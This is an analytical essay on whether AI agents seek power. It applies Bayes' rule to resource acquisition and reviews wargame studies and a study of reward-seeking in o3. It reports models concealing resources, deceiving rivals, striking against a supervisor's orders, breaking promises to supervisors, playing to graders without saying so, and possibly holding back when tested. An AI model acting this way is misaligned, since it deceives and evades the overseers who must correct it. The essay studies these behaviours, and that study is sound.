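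This result is narrower than the thesis. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts optimally, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also construct an environment in which an agent can achieve most goals more directly without seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally and covers a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

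### What an agent could use and what it would take

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue a resource even if it would be useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that an agent would pursue enough power to disempower humanity, rather than just some power, requires a further argument, which he does not find in Turner and colleagues' work.

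The definition of power supports him on this point. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose freely among n states has a power of n/(n + 1). A second state adds about 0.17, but the 101st adds only about 0.0001. An agent that already has many options would give up very little to get another, so even a slight concern for the people in its way could stop it.

Thorstad also questions what counting rearrangements of reward values can show. He values helping an old woman across the street far more than robbing her. Swapping the two values gives a possible reward function, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

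The count also depends on how a modeler divides up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions would then favor entering the network. If real agents behaved that way, developers could easily keep them harmless. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one outcome, the number of states is weak evidence of what agents will do.

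These objections make the theorem less useful for forecasting, but they do not show that trained agents are safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains a core of truth, but concedes that it does not help predict what an agent will do in the many situations where no option clearly offers more power than the others.

### When acquisition is evidence

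If agents gather resources whatever their goals, aligned and misaligned agents pool, and by Bayes' rule observing this behavior does not change q. Someone who accepts the strongest form of instrumental convergence may have good reason to start with a high q, but has no reason to raise it after seeing an agent acquire computing power. If Thorstad is right that most agents would stop well short of extremes, an extreme acquisition is much stronger evidence of misalignment.

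The table gives an illustrative case. Developers start with q at 0.10 and look for one kind of behavior at a time.

| Behavior | Probability if misaligned | Probability if aligned | q if they see it | q if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the computing power its task needs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Takes ten times what its task needs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Takes extra computing power and hides it | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

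Secretly gathering resources is the strongest evidence here that an agent is misaligned, because an aligned agent rarely has a reason to hide what it gathers. Finding no hidden resources is barely reassuring, since most misaligned agents would not have hidden any either.

Developers can recognize an excess only if they know how much the task requires, just as Chamberlain compared Germany's arms with what it needed for defense. Some tasks have no natural limit on the resources that would help. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's scenario in which an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computing equipment. The agent's goal is exactly what its developers asked for, but a low q would not make it safe, because more computing power always improves its chances.

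A state may hide its forces because an enemy could exploit what inspectors find, as Britain and Iraq feared. An agent seldom has such a reason to hide things from its own developers, so concealment should usually raise q by more than a refused inspection does. But developers would first have to rule out a fault in the agent's records. Even deliberate concealment would show only that the agent puts some goal above its developers' permission, and that goal might simply be finishing the task.

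Training can also change what an agent's visible behavior shows about its aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing an agent whenever it visibly seeks power could inadvertently reward it for seeking power more discreetly. If training brought a misaligned agent's probability of openly taking ten times what it needs down from 0.30 to 0.10, the same as an aligned agent's, seeing this behavior would no longer change q.

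### Language models in command of states

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary states, which makes it possible to see how the models interpret a rival's military moves. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight nations over 14 days. One model played all eight in each simulation. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

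All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when no conflict had started. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Their stated reasons included deterrence and striking first, so the models did at times treat rivals as threats. But Rivera and colleagues had described some nations as content with the world order and others as wanting to change it, and every agent could read all eight descriptions. Agents could therefore already know their rivals' broad aims, so a buildup could reveal less than in Kydd's spiral game. The races may have come from mutual fear, but each nation could also have been arming under its own momentum, as could the alliances in Richardson's data.

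The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. In simulations, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce these risks.

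In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the rival, predicted its next move, announced a move of their own and then chose a move, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war but did not include building weapons. Forces could only weaken during a game, so the results show how models interpret threats and deployments rather than buildups.

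At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

The models judged a rival's preparations differently, most clearly in a scenario where each side was told its opponent was about to launch a first strike. Claude noted that its intelligence was uncertain and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. By the fourth turn it was warning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it chose to de-escalate. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, concluded that its rival's repeated warnings were cover for final preparations and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. By then GPT-5.2 had been gradually increasing its use of nuclear weapons, so Gemini had evidence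 beyond the preparations. Recognizing a spiral did not always lead to restraint. In another game, Claude described one accurately and then chose multiple nuclear strikes.

The models did worse with accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and told only the model that had made the choice. These accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that such a move had been unintended, and opponents treated the moves as deliberate aggression.

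Some increase in suspicion was reasonable. Suppose a hostile rival goes beyond its announced move 60% of the time, while a peaceful one does so only by accident, 10% of the time. If q, here the probability that the rival is hostile, starts at 0.3, seeing the rival go beyond its announced move should raise q to 0.18/0.25, or 0.72. An observer that never allows for accidents would raise it to 1.

Payne's briefings may have encouraged such readings. They described one state as ideologically driven and the other as an imperialist power, so the models had reasons to predict hostility from the start. Payne ran only 21 games, so the differences between models are also uncertain. He cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models also failed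 to represent meaningful differences between opponents, and a model would need to represent such differences to tell a greedy state from a security seeker.

### Repeated trials and records of reasoning

Developers can run repeated experiments on an AI agent, which no government can do with a rival. Germany decided on its 1898 navy law once, and historians still disagree about why. Developers can run the same model from the same starting point hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and count how often it takes more resources than it needs. From these counts they can estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule, at least for models they trained to have known aims.

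Such estimates apply only to conditions like those of the trials. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Claude and Gemini had expected its restraint to continue, and a developer who had tested it only without deadlines could have made the same mistake. A model may also recognize a test and hold back, as a greedy state does in a low-stakes trial.

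Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, giving developers a kind of record that governments seldom have of a rival's deliberations. Payne had each model write its assessment and forecast before choosing a move, so that neither could be a justification written afterwards. Even so, in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

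*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with actions in two versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The tests were designed to reveal whether the models aimed to please the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training. The models mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of the records, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of the records, the models acted to please the grader without mentioning graders in their reasoning.

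Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

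### Testing a motive directly

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike, or "pool", as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Watching them for longer does not help tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed so that the two motives would lead to different actions.

Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same version of o3 and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, because a copy might have imitated that behavior. The researchers also left the preferences out of the test instructions, because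 a capable model might have disbelieved them or guessed that it was being tested.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues ran this about 300 times for each copy.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
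| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions of the model broke their promise less often in the second case, when the leadership wanted the task finished, whereas a model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken it more often. The gap between the two cases grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

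To run an equivalent test on states, researchers would need two copies of the German government of 1909 with opposite beliefs about Britain's plans, and would have to count the battleships each one ordered.

Thorstad, who argues that we can expect AI systems to have decent aims, asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This shows that the model can recognize what people consider wrong. But a model whose only aim was to please a grader would have given the same answer, so it is as weak a signal of aims as a government's assurance of peaceful intent.

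Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, the method correctly identified whom the model had learned to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

A finding that a model does not seek reward would be hard to trust, because training a model on invented documents sometimes fails to affect its behavior even when it can recall what they say. This training might also change the model in unintended ways, and more capable models may notice that someone has planted a belief. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

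The experiments measured honesty and coding style, not resource gathering, although Højmark and colleagues think the approach could be used to study other tendencies. Their test also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The two would behave alike while a grader was watching, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing graders that could no longer affect its goal.
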